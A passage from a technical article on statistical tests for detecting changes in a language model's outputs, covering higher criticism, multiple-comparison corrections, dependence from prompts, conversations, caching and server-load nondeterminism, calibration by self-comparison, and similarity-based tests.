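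$$\pi_j = \Pr\left(\left|B - \tfrac{T_j}{2}\right| \ge \left|X_j - \tfrac{T_j}{2}\right|\right), \qquad B \sim \mathrm{Bin}(T_j, \tfrac12).$$

A word that appears only once always has a p-value of 1, and a word that appears five times has a p-value of at least 0.0625. For batches of unequal size, *Higher Criticism for Discriminating Word-Frequency Tables and Authorship Attribution* (Kipnis, 2019) replaces the $\tfrac12$ with the first batch's share of all the other words.

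The second step sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, $\pi_{(1)} \le \dots \le \pi_{(k)}$. In an unchanged system, about $k\pi_{(i)}$ categories should have p-values no larger than $\pi_{(i)}$, whereas the observed number is $i$. The standardised excess is

$$\mathrm{HC}_i = \frac{i - k\pi_{(i)}}{\sqrt{k\pi_{(i)}(1-\pi_{(i)})}}.$$

The test statistic is the maximum of $\mathrm{HC}_i$ over the smallest p-values, often the lowest 5% or 10% of them. These are the first six words in the example:

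| $i$ | Word | First batch | Second batch | p-value | Expected by chance | $\mathrm{HC}_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | seamless | 0 | 16 | 0.000031 | 0.15 | 2.2 |
| 2 | tapestry | 2 | 22 | 0.000036 | 0.18 | 4.3 |
| 3 | testament | 3 | 24 | 0.000049 | 0.25 | 5.6 |
| 4 | pivotal | 5 | 28 | 0.000066 | 0.33 | 6.4 |
| 5 | nuanced | 9 | 35 | 0.000106 | 0.53 | 6.1 |
| 6 | harbour | 21 | 3 | 0.000277 | 1.39 | 3.9 |

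The maximum is 6.4, at the fourth word. If the p-values were independent and uniformly distributed, an unchanged system would reach that value in fewer than 3% of comparisons, so higher criticism rejects equality at the 5% level. The Bonferroni-corrected p-value is 0.15.

The higher criticism statistic approaches its limiting distribution slowly, so analysts usually simulate the threshold. Simulations that assume independence may set it too low for text. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, Kashtan and Kipnis (2023) used higher criticism to look for human edits in ChatGPT-written biographies, giving each sentence a p-value based on how predictable it was to another language model. With one of the two scoring models reported, 12 of 18 edited biographies exceeded the simulated 5% threshold, but so did 3 of the 18 unedited originals, where about one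 would be expected. Three is too few to prove that the threshold was wrong, but Kashtan and Kipnis recommend setting it from complete unedited documents when enough are available. Someone monitoring a model can similarly set the threshold by reshuffling whole responses between the two samples, which also allows for dependence between words.

### How rare and how weak a change can be

Donoho and Kipnis describe a sparse change with two numbers. The first, $\beta$, is its rarity: about $k^{1-\beta}$ of the $k$ categories change, so a larger $\beta$ means fewer changed categories. The second, $r$, is its strength. In each changed category, the probability moves from $p_j$ to $q_j$, where

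$$\sqrt{q_j} = \sqrt{p_j} \pm \sqrt{\frac{r\ln k}{2m}},$$

or to zero if the right side is negative.

In the high-count case, every category's expected count is much larger than $\ln k$. A changed category then has an expected z score of about $\sqrt{r\ln k}$ in absolute value. The largest of $k$ z scores from unchanged categories is about $\sqrt{2\ln k}$, so a category with $r$ well below 2 usually doesn't stand out individually. Higher criticism has the detection boundary

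$$\rho_{\text{high}}(\beta) = \begin{cases} 2(\beta - \tfrac12), & \tfrac12 \le \beta < \tfrac34,\\[2pt] 2\left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2, & \tfrac34 \le \beta \le 1.\end{cases}$$

If $r$ is above the boundary and the thresholds are suitable, the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss both tend to zero as the table grows. If $r$ is below the boundary, the test does no better than guessing.

In the low-count case, expected counts are much smaller than $\ln k$. The disappearance of a category is then nearly invisible, and the evidence comes from categories that jump to about $\tfrac r2\ln k$ appearances in the second batch. For $\beta$ between $\tfrac12$ and about 0.92, the boundary is

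$$\rho_{\text{low}}(\beta) = 2(1+\sqrt2)\left(\beta-\tfrac12\right).$$

For larger $\beta$, it is the smaller solution $r$ of

$$\beta + \frac r2 = \frac{1+\ln(r\ln 2)}{\ln 2}.$$

This condition is taken from the paper's derivation because the closed formula printed for that range contains an error. At $\beta = 1$, the boundary reaches $2/\ln 2$, or about 2.89, which corresponds to $\log_2 k$ appearances. A word absent from the first batch and seen $y$ times in the second has a p-value of $2^{1-y}$, so a single new word among 10,000 begins to stand out at about 13 appearances.

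With 10,000 categories, the boundaries correspond to these values:

| $\beta$ | Changed categories | $r$, high counts | Expected z score | $r$, low counts | Appearances in second batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40 | 0.20 | 1.4 | 0.48 | 2.2 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 0.50 | 2.1 | 1.21 | 5.6 |
| 0.9 | 2 or 3 | 0.94 | 2.9 | 1.93 | 8.9 |

These limits are for very large tables, and real comparisons need stronger changes. For five changed words among 5,000, the high-count boundary is at a z score of about 2.3, but the stock words had z scores of about 4 and the result was still only moderately significant. Donoho and Kipnis's simulations with 100,000 categories agreed with the theoretical curves, but Donoho and Kipnis placed the boundary where power first clearly exceeded the false-alarm rate, and detection at that point is far from reliable.

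With high counts, a test based on the smallest p-value has the boundary $2(1-\sqrt{1-\beta})^2$ for every $\beta$ above $\tfrac12$. It matches higher criticism when changes are very rare, but needs a stronger change when $\beta$ is between $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac34$. At $\beta = 0.6$, for instance, it needs $r = 0.27$ instead of 0.20. In this range the best evidence is an excess of moderately small p-values, around $k^{-2r}$. With 10,000 categories and $r = 0.2$, $k^{-2r}$ is about 0.025, and about 250 unchanged categories would have p-values that small by chance.

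Kipnis shows that no other way of combining these p-values can improve on the high-count boundary. Donoho and Kipnis conjecture that higher criticism is not optimal when counts are very low.

Knowing the original frequencies also makes detection easier. It halves the boundary for high counts and removes it for low counts, where any positive $r$ is detectable in the limit. An observer who knows that a phrase almost never occurs can notice a change after only a few appearances. With only one small earlier batch, the observer couldn't tell whether the phrase had been nearly impossible or just uncommon. A large reference batch should therefore be especially useful for finding new stock phrases.

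### When a sum works better

With high counts, each changed category adds about $r\ln k$ to Pearson's statistic, whose standard deviation is about $\sqrt{2k}$. The statistic therefore becomes effective when the number of changed categories is near $\sqrt k$, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor. With 10,000 categories and $r = 0.5$, ten changes raise it by about a third of a standard deviation, and a hundred raise it by more than three.

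Cai and colleagues prove a similar result for DELVE, their test for word counts. For changes of the strength Donoho and Kipnis consider, its power tends to 1 if the number of changed words is at least of order $\sqrt k$ and those words are not much rarer than average. With fewer changed words, DELVE loses power and higher criticism is the stronger test. Cai and colleagues suggest a variant of DELVE based on the largest standardised contribution from any single word, but leave this to future work.

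DELVE has the advantage when a change is spread thinly over the whole vocabulary. Suppose 10,000 words each appear about 100 times per batch, and an update makes half of them 2.8% more frequent and the other half 2.8% less frequent. The l1 distance is 0.028, and each word has an expected z score of ±0.2. DELVE would detect this change nearly nine times in ten at the 5% level. The expected standardised excess of small p-values, taken over the smallest tenth, is at most about 2.2, which is roughly the maximum an unchanged system reaches by chance.

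### Identifying the words that changed

Higher criticism also produces a list of categories that may have changed, which are those with p-values no larger than the one at which the maximum occurs. In the example these are "seamless", "tapestry", "testament" and "pivotal", from which a reader can see that the update affected a particular style of prose. The list is incomplete, because "nuanced" also became more common but falls just outside it.

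Kipnis used this method on the *Federalist Papers*, essays on the US constitution that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under one pseudonym. In a comparison of all of Hamilton's known essays with all of Madison's, the method selected 378 of the 1,500 most common words. That is far more than $\sqrt{1{,}500}$, or about 39, so the difference between the two writers was not sparse. In further comparisons, the words with the smallest p-values tended to be those an author used at a steady rate across documents, rather than words tied to a topic. If this also holds for language models, the selected words would be more likely to reflect a change in style than a change in what users ask about.

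Selecting the categories that changed requires a correction for multiple comparisons, because testing 5,000 unchanged words separately at the 1% level would flag up to about 50 of them. The higher criticism threshold doesn't limit the share of false selections either, and Kashtan and Kipnis treat the selected sentences only as candidates for further examination.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does limit that share. An analyst chooses a tolerable rate $q$, finds the largest $i$ for which $\pi_{(i)} \le qi/k$, and selects the $i$ categories with the smallest p-values. If the p-values are independent, the expected proportion of false selections is at most $q$. In the example, setting $q = 10\%$ selects the same four words as higher criticism, while $q = 5\%$ selects none, even though higher criticism rejects equality at the 5% level. The data can thus be sufficient to detect a change but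 not to identify which words changed. The analyst can then collect new batches and test only the four words selected at $q = 10\%$, correcting for four comparisons instead of 5,000.

Searching for the changed word also takes more data, though not in proportion to the number of words searched. By a normal approximation, detecting a 175% rise in the use of "goblin" with 80% power takes about 10 expected mentions in the first batch if the analyst names the word in advance, and about 34 if the word is one of 5,000 candidates tested with a Bonferroni correction.

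Once OpenAI knew which words to track, it could look for their source. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, so the word was nearly 80 times as frequent there as elsewhere. OpenAI then found that a training reward for this personality favoured outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. It removed the reward, but it had already started training GPT-5.5, which also overused the words.

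## When responses are not independent or identically distributed

The tests so far treat every response in a batch as an independent draw from one distribution. Real batches often break this assumption. Different prompts have different output distributions, repeated answers to one prompt resemble each other, and later words or turns depend on earlier ones. Caches and server load can also make responses to unrelated prompts depend on each other.

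Responses to different prompts can still be independent and identically distributed. If the observer picks each prompt at random from a large pool and sends it once, each response is an independent draw from the pool's average response distribution. This can fail when prompts repeat or when the observer fixes the list in advance.

### The refusal counts again

Suppose each batch of 2,000 in the earlier comparison of 60 refusals with 80 consists of ten responses to each of 200 prompts. The assistant refuses ten of the prompts with probability 0.6 before an update and 0.8 after it, and never refuses the other 190. The expected counts are still 60 and 80. The strength of the evidence depends on how much the difference of 20 would vary by chance, which depends on how the observer chose the prompts.

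If all the responses are independent draws, each batch's count has a variance of $2{,}000 \times 0.035 \times 0.965$, where 0.035 is the pooled rate. The difference between the two counts has twice that variance, about 135, and so a standard deviation of 11.6. Dividing the observed difference of 20 by 11.6 gives the original $z$ of 1.72.

Now suppose that the observer draws 200 new prompts for each batch, from a pool in which 5% of prompts are sensitive. Let $x$ be the refusal probability of a randomly drawn prompt and $c$ the number of responses to it. The number of refusals for that prompt has variance

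$$c\,\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)] + c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x).$$

The first term is the variance from randomness in the answers, and the second is the variance from whether the sampled prompt is sensitive. Before the update they are $10 \times 0.05 \times 0.24 = 0.12$ and $100 \times 0.36 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 1.71$, which add up to 1.83. After the update they are 0.08 and 3.04, which add up to 3.12. Over 200 prompts, the two counts have variances of 366 and 624. Their difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{990} = 31.5$, so $z$ is only 0.64.

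If both batches use the same 200 prompts, prompt sampling adds no variance, and only the answers to the ten sensitive prompts can vary. Their variance is $100 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 24$ before the update and $100 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 16$ after it. The standard deviation of the difference is $\sqrt{40} = 6.3$, so $z$ is 3.16.

| Assumption | Variance of the difference | $z$ | Two-sided p-value |
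|---|---|---|---|
| All responses independent | 135 | 1.72 | 0.085 |
| New prompts in each batch | 990 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Same prompts in both batches | 40 | 3.16 | 0.002 |

The standard z test can raise too many false alarms or miss real changes, depending on whether the two samples use the same prompts. With new prompts each time, the test would give a false alarm in about 43% of comparisons at a nominal 5% level if the system were unchanged and had a 3% refusal rate. With the same prompts, it would give a false alarm only about 0.2% of the time, but it would detect this update in only a third of comparisons. A test with the correct variance would detect it in nearly nine out of ten.

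### Fixed prompts or a sample of prompts

The split into two variances comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats benchmark questions as a random sample from a larger unseen population. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers to the same question as if they were independent, and recommends analysing differences question by question when two models answer the same questions.

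Miller's paired formula gives a $z$ of about 2.26 in the example, not 3.16. The ten sensitive prompts each changed by two refusals on average while the other 190 didn't change, and the formula includes this variation between prompts as a further source of uncertainty. The extra term is appropriate for testing whether refusals have risen across the whole population of prompts, since another 200 prompts might include more or fewer of the affected kind. It isn't needed for testing only whether the system has changed, because if the system hasn't changed, every prompt has the same refusal probability as before and there is no such variation to include. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same distinction, and explains that only the randomness of the answers matters for a specific set of questions.

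The best way to allocate queries also differs between the two designs. With new prompts in each batch, doubling the repeats from ten to twenty leaves $z$ at 0.64, because nearly all the variance comes from the choice of prompts. Sending 2,000 different prompts once each takes half as many queries and gives 1.72. With a fixed list, 2,000 prompts sent once each give the same 3.16 as 200 prompts sent ten times, if 5% of the prompts are sensitive in both cases. The longer list covers more of the system's behavior, while repeats show how much the answers to each prompt vary.

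Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove randomness from the answers. In one of Miller's examples, a model's probability of answering a true/false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, every probability becomes 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Temperature 0 can also hide changes that monitoring is meant to detect. If the first token decides whether the assistant refuses, the assistant would refuse all ten sensitive prompts at temperature 0 both before and after the update.

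Prompts can also be related to one another, as when a reading-comprehension benchmark asks several questions about one passage or a multilingual benchmark translates one question many times. Miller uses clustered standard errors, which add the observed covariances between answers in the same group. On DROP, a benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which translates 250 mathematics questions, it was 1.88 times the ordinary one. The software library *evalci* (2026) uses a bootstrap, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the data, in this case whole groups instead of single answers. These corrections matter when the observer wants to generalise to other prompts. Related prompts on a fixed list don't invalidate a test of whether the system has changed on that list, as long as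 the answers are independent.

Repeated-measures analysis of variance extends the paired comparison to three or more batches with the same prompts. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that, with two models, the F statistic from this analysis is the square of Miller's paired statistic. The same paper replaces clustered standard errors with a model that gives each group of questions its own random offset, which assumes that any two questions in a group are equally correlated.

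All these corrections rely on normal approximations. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that clustered intervals of this kind can fail on small datasets. Even a batch of 2,000 responses can be too small if, as in the example, all the refusals come from ten prompts.

A permutation test avoids the approximation if it reshuffles the right units. If each batch uses new prompts, the analyst should reshuffle whole prompts and keep the ten answers to each together. If both batches use the same fixed list, the analyst can swap each prompt's two sets of ten answers as blocks. Swapping blocks is safer than reshuffling single answers within a prompt because it remains valid even if the ten answers depend on one another. If refusals rise from six to eight on each of the ten sensitive prompts, only 2 of the 1,024 possible patterns of swaps give a difference of 20 refusals in either direction,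 so the p-value is about 0.002.

### One response to each of many prompts

Sending thousands of prompts once each works well for refusals, where there are two categories. In the sparse regime it can fail completely.

Garg, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples*, consider $n$ distributions over the same $k$ categories, with a fixed number of independent draws from each. In monitoring, each distribution could belong to a prompt, a user or a day. The aim is to test a property of their average, $\bar p$. One draw from each is enough to estimate $\bar p$, and the total number needed is on the order of $k/\epsilon^2$, the same as for identical distributions. When the distributions are identical, testing needs fewer draws than estimation, but this advantage is lost with only one draw from each distribution. With at most $k/2$ distributions, no test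 can then reliably tell whether the average is uniform or far from uniform, so sublinear testing, in which the number of samples grows more slowly than $k$, is impossible in general.

The proof compares two cases, each with 500 prompts and 1,000 possible responses. In the first, each prompt has two equally likely responses that it shares with no other prompt, so the average distribution is uniform over all 1,000. In the second, each prompt has only one response, which no other prompt shares, so the average distribution covers only 500 responses and its l1 distance from uniform is 1. In both cases, an observer who sends each prompt once sees 500 different responses. The observer could still tell the cases apart by knowing in advance which responses are possible, so Garg and colleagues relabel the responses at random, which gives the data exactly the same distribution in both cases.

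Comparing two batches also fails under this construction. Suppose a system has two equally likely answers to each prompt, and an update makes it always give one of them. With one response per prompt in each batch, about 250 of the 500 prompts will receive the same answer both times, the same number as if the system hadn't changed. Pairing responses by prompt therefore doesn't reveal the change, even though the output distribution has moved by an l1 distance of 1 on every prompt.

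Sampling a second response to each prompt reveals the difference, because the two responses always agree after the update but agreed only half the time before it. Ten prompts would be almost enough to be sure of the change.

### What two or three draws recover

Garg and colleagues turn this observation into a general test of uniformity. As with identical distributions, the test estimates the collision probability $\sum_j \bar p_j^2$, which is $1/k$ for a uniform average and larger for any other. This quantity is an average over all pairs of prompts, including each prompt paired with itself. Two responses per prompt give an unbiased estimate of it:

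$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left(\sum_{i} C_{ii} + 2\sum_{i<h} C_{ih}\right).$$

Here $C_{ii}$ is 1 if the two responses to prompt $i$ match, and $C_{ih}$ is 1 if the first responses to prompts $i$ and $h$ match. Otherwise they are 0. Observing $C_{ii}$ requires two responses per prompt. In the construction with 500 prompts, the terms for different prompts are always zero, so all the evidence comes from the $C_{ii}$ terms. They make the expected estimate 0.001 when each prompt has two possible answers and 0.002 when it has one.

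Up to constants, the test needs $\sqrt k/\epsilon^2 + 1/\epsilon^4$ prompts. For Llama 3's vocabulary and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the two terms are about 9,000 and 625, so the test needs roughly as many prompts as it would if the distributions were identical. The same result holds for any known reference distribution, because the observer can divide the categories to make the reference uniform.

For closeness testing, which compares two unknown average distributions, Garg and colleagues use three responses per prompt. Like Batu and colleagues, they treat common and rare categories separately. They use one response for the common categories and the other two to supply matches for the rare ones. The test needs on the order of $k^{2/3}/\epsilon^{8/3}$ prompts. The growth with $k$ is the best possible, but the dependence on $\epsilon$ is worse than for identical distributions. In the vocabulary example,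 this gives about 186,000 prompts before constants, compared with 21,700 responses for the statistic of Chan and colleagues. Garg and colleagues strongly believe that two responses per prompt would also suffice for closeness. The third simplifies the proof by keeping the sorting of categories independent of the l2 test.

The observer can also keep the ordinary tests by choosing a prompt at random from the list for every request, with repetition allowed, instead of sending each prompt exactly once. Each response is then an independent draw from the average distribution. With 500 requests and 500 prompts, about 250 pairs of responses will come from the same prompt, and these pairs provide the evidence that is missing when each prompt is sent only once. Garg and colleagues prove the equivalent result for a Poisson number of draws from each distribution. Even with a mean of one draw, all the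 guarantees for identical distributions still hold.

### Why the prompt labels matter

Two responses per prompt don't help if the analyst pools them without tracking which prompt each one answered. Garg and colleagues prove that, with two draws from each distribution, no test based only on the pooled responses can reliably detect every departure from uniformity of l1 distance 0.02 or more. This holds even when the number of distributions is a fixed fraction of $k$.

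Their counterexample divides the categories into blocks of $s$ categories, with two prompts per block. In the uniform case, three quarters of the blocks have two prompts that are each uniform over the whole block. In the remaining quarter, the two prompts are uniform over opposite halves. In the non-uniform case, both prompts in every block favour some categories over others, and their preferences mostly cancel, which leaves the average at an l1 distance of about 0.09 from uniform. These are the expected numbers of matching pairs per block, averaged over blocks:

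| | Same prompt | Different prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average is uniform | $2.5/s$ | $3/s$ | $5.5/s$ |
| Average is not uniform | $3/s$ | $2.5/s$ | $5.5/s$ |

The pooled data show only the total number of matches, which is the same in both cases. The expected numbers of three-way and four-way matches are also the same, and the proof shows that the complete tables of pooled counts are almost indistinguishable. With the prompt labels, the analyst can give same-prompt matches twice the weight of matches between prompts, which corrects for each block having four comparisons between its two prompts but only one within each prompt. The estimated collision probability is then $1/s$ in the uniform case and $1.0625/s$ in the other.

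A monitoring log should therefore keep a prompt identifier with every response. If the prompt list is fixed, responses can also be compared prompt by prompt, which can detect changes that cancel out when averaged across prompts. The impossibility results describe worst cases. Ordinary tests work if every prompt's response distribution is close enough to the average, but prompts as different as "Name a city" and "Write a sorting function" do not meet that condition.

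### Words within a response and turns within a conversation

A language model generates each token based on the tokens before it, so repeats of a word cluster within a response. A response that mentions a goblin once is likely to mention it again.

Suppose a word appears in 20 of 1,000 responses in one batch and 28 of 1,000 in the next, and each response that contains it uses it five times. Comparing total occurrences, 100 against 140, gives a $z$ of 2.58 and a p-value of 0.01. Comparing the number of responses that contain the word gives a $z$ of 1.17 and a p-value of 0.24. The first comparison overstates the evidence because it treats the five occurrences in each response as independent.

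Clustering distorts a test more when its statistic sums over many words. When the system is unchanged, each category contributes zero on average to $Z$ under independence. If a word always appears in groups of $c$ within a response, the variance of $X_j - Y_j$ is $c$ times as large, and the word contributes $c - 1$ on average. With 1,000 words that always come in pairs, the expected value of $Z$ is about 1,000, but its standard deviation under independence would be at most 45, so the test would reject equality nearly every time. DELVE has the same weakness because it also treats the words within a response as independent. Reshuffling whole responses gives a valid threshold for either statistic.

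Conversations also create dependence between exchanges. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes each exchange by its prompt, the response and any feedback from users or tools. Later prompts may depend on everything that came before, so it is hard to justify treating single exchanges as exchangeable, which permutation tests require. Xie proposes treating the whole interaction as the unit of analysis.

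Suppose the 2,000 responses in each sample come from 500 conversations of four turns each, and an assistant that refuses the first request also refuses the user's three attempts to rephrase it. The 60 and 80 refusals then come from only 15 and 20 conversations, and $z$ falls from 1.72 to 0.86. A test can account for this dependence by reducing each conversation to a single score, such as whether it contains a refusal, and reshuffling conversations instead of turns. If one user may hold many conversations, reshuffling users is safer.

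Even a valid comparison of conversations mixes changes in the system with changes in how users respond to it. If an update makes the assistant's first answer longer, users may ask different follow-up questions, which will also change the later responses. Almost every live conversation also has a unique history, so the log holds only one response to each history, and Garg and colleagues' impossibility result applies in that case. To isolate changes in the system, an observer can replay a fixed set of recorded conversations up to a chosen turn and sample several responses to each. This makes the earlier turns a fixed part of the prompt.

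### Caching

Some services store the complete answer to a request and return it when an identical request arrives. Repeating a prompt ten times then produces one draw and nine copies. In the refusal example with fixed prompts, 60 and 80 refusals would mean the assistant refused six of the sensitive prompts in the first sample and eight in the second. The variance of the difference is ten times as large as it would be without the stored answers, so $z$ falls from 3.16 to 1.0.

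Cached copies are easy to spot in long responses at temperature 1, because independent draws of several hundred tokens rarely match, but harder to spot in one-word answers. A permutation test that swaps each prompt's answers between batches as a block stays valid in either case, provided no cached answer carries over from the first batch to the second. If one does, the second batch repeats old answers, which can hide a change.

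A prefix cache stores the model's intermediate calculations for the opening of a prompt, but the model still samples a new answer. The cache can alter the result slightly because the software may divide the remaining calculation differently.

### How server load changes the output

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Language models add millions of numbers to produce each token. If the two most probable tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and all the text that follows may then differ.

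Thinking Machines Lab argues that the variation arises mainly because a server processes several users' requests together. The number of requests in the group affects how the software divides up its sums, and so the order of addition. That number depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can see or control. Many engineers had attributed the variation to processor cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order, but the lab argues that this is mostly wrong. A graphics processor that repeats the same matrix multiplication returns exactly the same result each time, and the calculations a model uses to generate text almost never depend on which core finishes first. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) also distinguishes variation from run to run from variation caused by the surrounding requests.

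Thinking Machines Lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times at temperature 0. The responses should have been identical, but there were 80 different ones, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Checking two runs for exact equality would have shown a difference more than 92% of the time, but comparing only their first 100 tokens would have shown none.

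Hardware also affects a model's outputs. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature 0 in 12 configurations, combining two types of graphics processor, two numbers of processors and three sizes of request group. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model using the common 16-bit format BF16, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across configurations. The length of its answers to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. With 32-bit arithmetic, both figures were zero. For the models that don't write out long reasoning, the standard deviations in accuracy on the same problems were below 2 points. Yuan and colleagues attribute the rounding differences to the scheduling of parallel threads, which Thinking Machines Lab considers an incomplete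 explanation, quoting their passage as an example, but the measurements don't depend on which account is right.

Some models link different users' requests more directly. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. *DiFR* (2025) notes that if experts have limited capacity, which ones process a token may depend on the contents of other users' requests.

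Engineers can remove the effect of load with batch-invariant kernels, which are low-level routines that add numbers in the same order however many requests the server handles at once. With them, all 1,000 Feynman responses were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 responses took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after improvements. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that the serving systems SGLang and vLLM both support these kernels, but that deterministic generation is still largely confined to debugging and verification, perhaps because it is slower. *CoRun* (2026) proposes a remedy with less overhead, which pads every group of requests to the same size so that the server can keep using most of its ordinary fast routines. Batch-invariant kernels can still give different results on different types of processor, a problem that *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference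 Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) aims to solve. For now, an outside observer should expect some variation from any commercial endpoint.

How much numerical randomness matters depends on what the observer records. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* considers the deliberate randomness of sampling at an ordinary temperature far larger than the numerical randomness. But the numerical effect isn't always negligible. At a point where two of Yuan and colleagues' runs diverged, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75% in one run and 46.64% in the other. A test could detect a consistent difference of that size with about 4,000 responses per batch. Yuan and colleagues chose this example to illustrate a divergence, so most tokens will differ by less.

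Numerical variation can also break independence, because requests sent in the same minute may share a server and load level. If one batch is collected on a quiet night and the next on a busy afternoon, their output distributions may differ slightly even though the model is the same. Spreading both batches over the same hours and days of the week reduces the risk of such differences. An observer comparing two endpoints can alternate requests between them so both are tested under similar conditions.

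### Comparing a system with itself

An observer can't list every source of dependence in someone else's servers, but can check whether a test gives too many false alarms by repeatedly running it on two new batches from a system that has not changed. A 5% test should reject equality in about 50 of 1,000 independent comparisons, with a standard deviation of about 7. If it rejects in 90, its threshold is too low.

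*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* used 1,000 such comparisons for each of five open models. Its method tracks the probabilities that a model assigns to possible first tokens, which fluctuate even when the prompt stays the same. The probabilities that GPT-4.1 returned for the single-letter prompt "x" fluctuated around their averages throughout a two-week period. To reproduce this noise on its own machines, the study mixed its 16 test prompts with 48 random requests from real users and shuffled them before processing.

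*KBF* (2026), a method for checking whether an endpoint serves the model it advertises, calibrates itself on a trusted endpoint. The auditor records the reference answers, resends the same probes at temperature 0, and counts the answers that no longer match. The method uses an upper confidence bound on the mismatch rate as the normal noise level. If 5 of 200 answers changed, the 95% bound would be about 5.2%. This calculation treats the probes as independent trials with the same error rate. Differences in error rate between fixed probes matter little, because they make the total number of mismatches less variable, but a busy server could disturb many answers at once and make the bound too low.

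A test can also allow for several normal conditions. *API-TAIL* (2026) runs the expected model locally under every serving configuration on a list and simulates audits of honest providers. For each configuration, it finds the number of atypical responses that an honest provider would exceed at most 5% of the time, then uses the largest of these numbers as the threshold. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% for every configuration on the list, apart from simulation error. The threshold lowers the test's power when the real configuration is less noisy than the noisiest one on the list, and the 5% limit doesn't cover unlisted configurations, which a provider may use.

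The self-comparison has to separate the two batches in the same way as the real comparison will. Randomly splitting one day's responses into halves spreads bursts of load and cached answers over both, so the test will look sound even if it fails between days. Comparing batches from different days would expose the problem. An observer who plans to use new prompts each month must also use new prompts in the self-comparison. If the self-comparison reused one list, the standard z test for refusals would have a false-alarm rate of about 0.2% there but 43% in actual use.

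When a test compares a commercial endpoint with itself, an alarm may also reflect a real change that the provider didn't announce. Running the same test on an open model with fixed weights and software rules this out, although the observer's own server may be less noisy than the provider's.

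## When the set of possible outputs is not fixed

A test that counts categories needs some responses to repeat, and long responses almost never do. The probability that two responses are identical falls exponentially with their length. If two responses that have matched so far match on the next token with probability 0.8, they will match on all of their first 62 tokens only about once in a million pairs. This probability matters for the test, rather than the number of possible responses, which also grows exponentially with length but includes nearly all gibberish that the model would never write.

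Suppose each of two batches holds 250 responses to the same prompt, and any two responses have a one-in-a-million chance of being identical. A batch contains $250 \times 249/2 = 31{,}125$ pairs, so the expected number of matches within it is about 0.03. In nearly nine out of ten such comparisons, all 500 responses will be different. Every category then has a count of one and contributes zero to $Z$. The l1 distance between the observed frequencies is 2, the largest possible, whether or not the system has changed. Reshuffling the responses between batches changes neither $Z$ nor the distance, so a permutation test gives a p-value of 1. A batch would need about 4,500 responses for the expected number of matches within it to reach ten.

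An analyst can merge the responses into coarser categories, or keep them whole and measure how similar they are.

### Merging responses into coarser categories

Merging categories can only shrink the l1 distance. If $G$ runs over the groups, then

$$\sum_G \Big|\sum_{j\in G}(p_j - q_j)\Big| \le \sum_j |p_j - q_j| ,$$

because gains and losses within a group cancel before the absolute value is taken. The two sides are equal only if, within each group, no category gains probability while another loses it. The inequality also covers a labelling rule with some randomness in it, such as an AI judge, as long as the same rule labels both batches.

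Merging is often worthwhile anyway because it reduces $k$. By the closeness-test bound, detecting an l1 distance of 0.2 over a million categories takes about 85,000 responses per batch, ignoring constants. If merging leaves ten categories and halves the distance, about 320 responses per batch are enough.

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, reduced each text to a single number, such as its word count, emotional tone or perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text. They compared these numbers using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. On fictional reviews, news stories and tweets from five OpenAI models, word count and the share of long words separated the models well. Reading ease and the number of common verbs did not separate some pairs of models.

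Such summaries are poor at detecting partial changes. The cumulative perplexity distributions of two successive OpenAI models differed by up to 0.365, but when 1% of the texts in a sample came from the other model, the test missed the difference with 22,000 texts per sample. A 1% mixture can move the cumulative distribution by at most 0.00365, and at that sample size the test needs a gap of about 0.013 to reject at the 5% level. The two p-values, 1.000 and 0.995, are so high that the samples probably shared most of their texts, but the test would rarely have detected the change with independent samples either.

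An observer who has a copy of the model's weights can use a more informative summary. *DiFR* describes a rank-based test that takes one response per prompt from the endpoint and typically 100 from the local copy. It scores each response by how highly the local model ranks the response's tokens. If the two distributions are equal, the endpoint's score is equally likely to have any rank among the local scores. This test isn't available for closed models such as GPT or Claude.

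### Comparing responses by similarity

A kernel test uses a function $\kappa(y, y')$ that measures how similar two responses are. It compares the average similarity within each batch with the average similarity between them. Let $Y$ and $Y'$ be independent responses from the first system, and $W$ and $W'$ independent responses from the second. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(Y,Y') + \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(W,W') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(Y,W).$$

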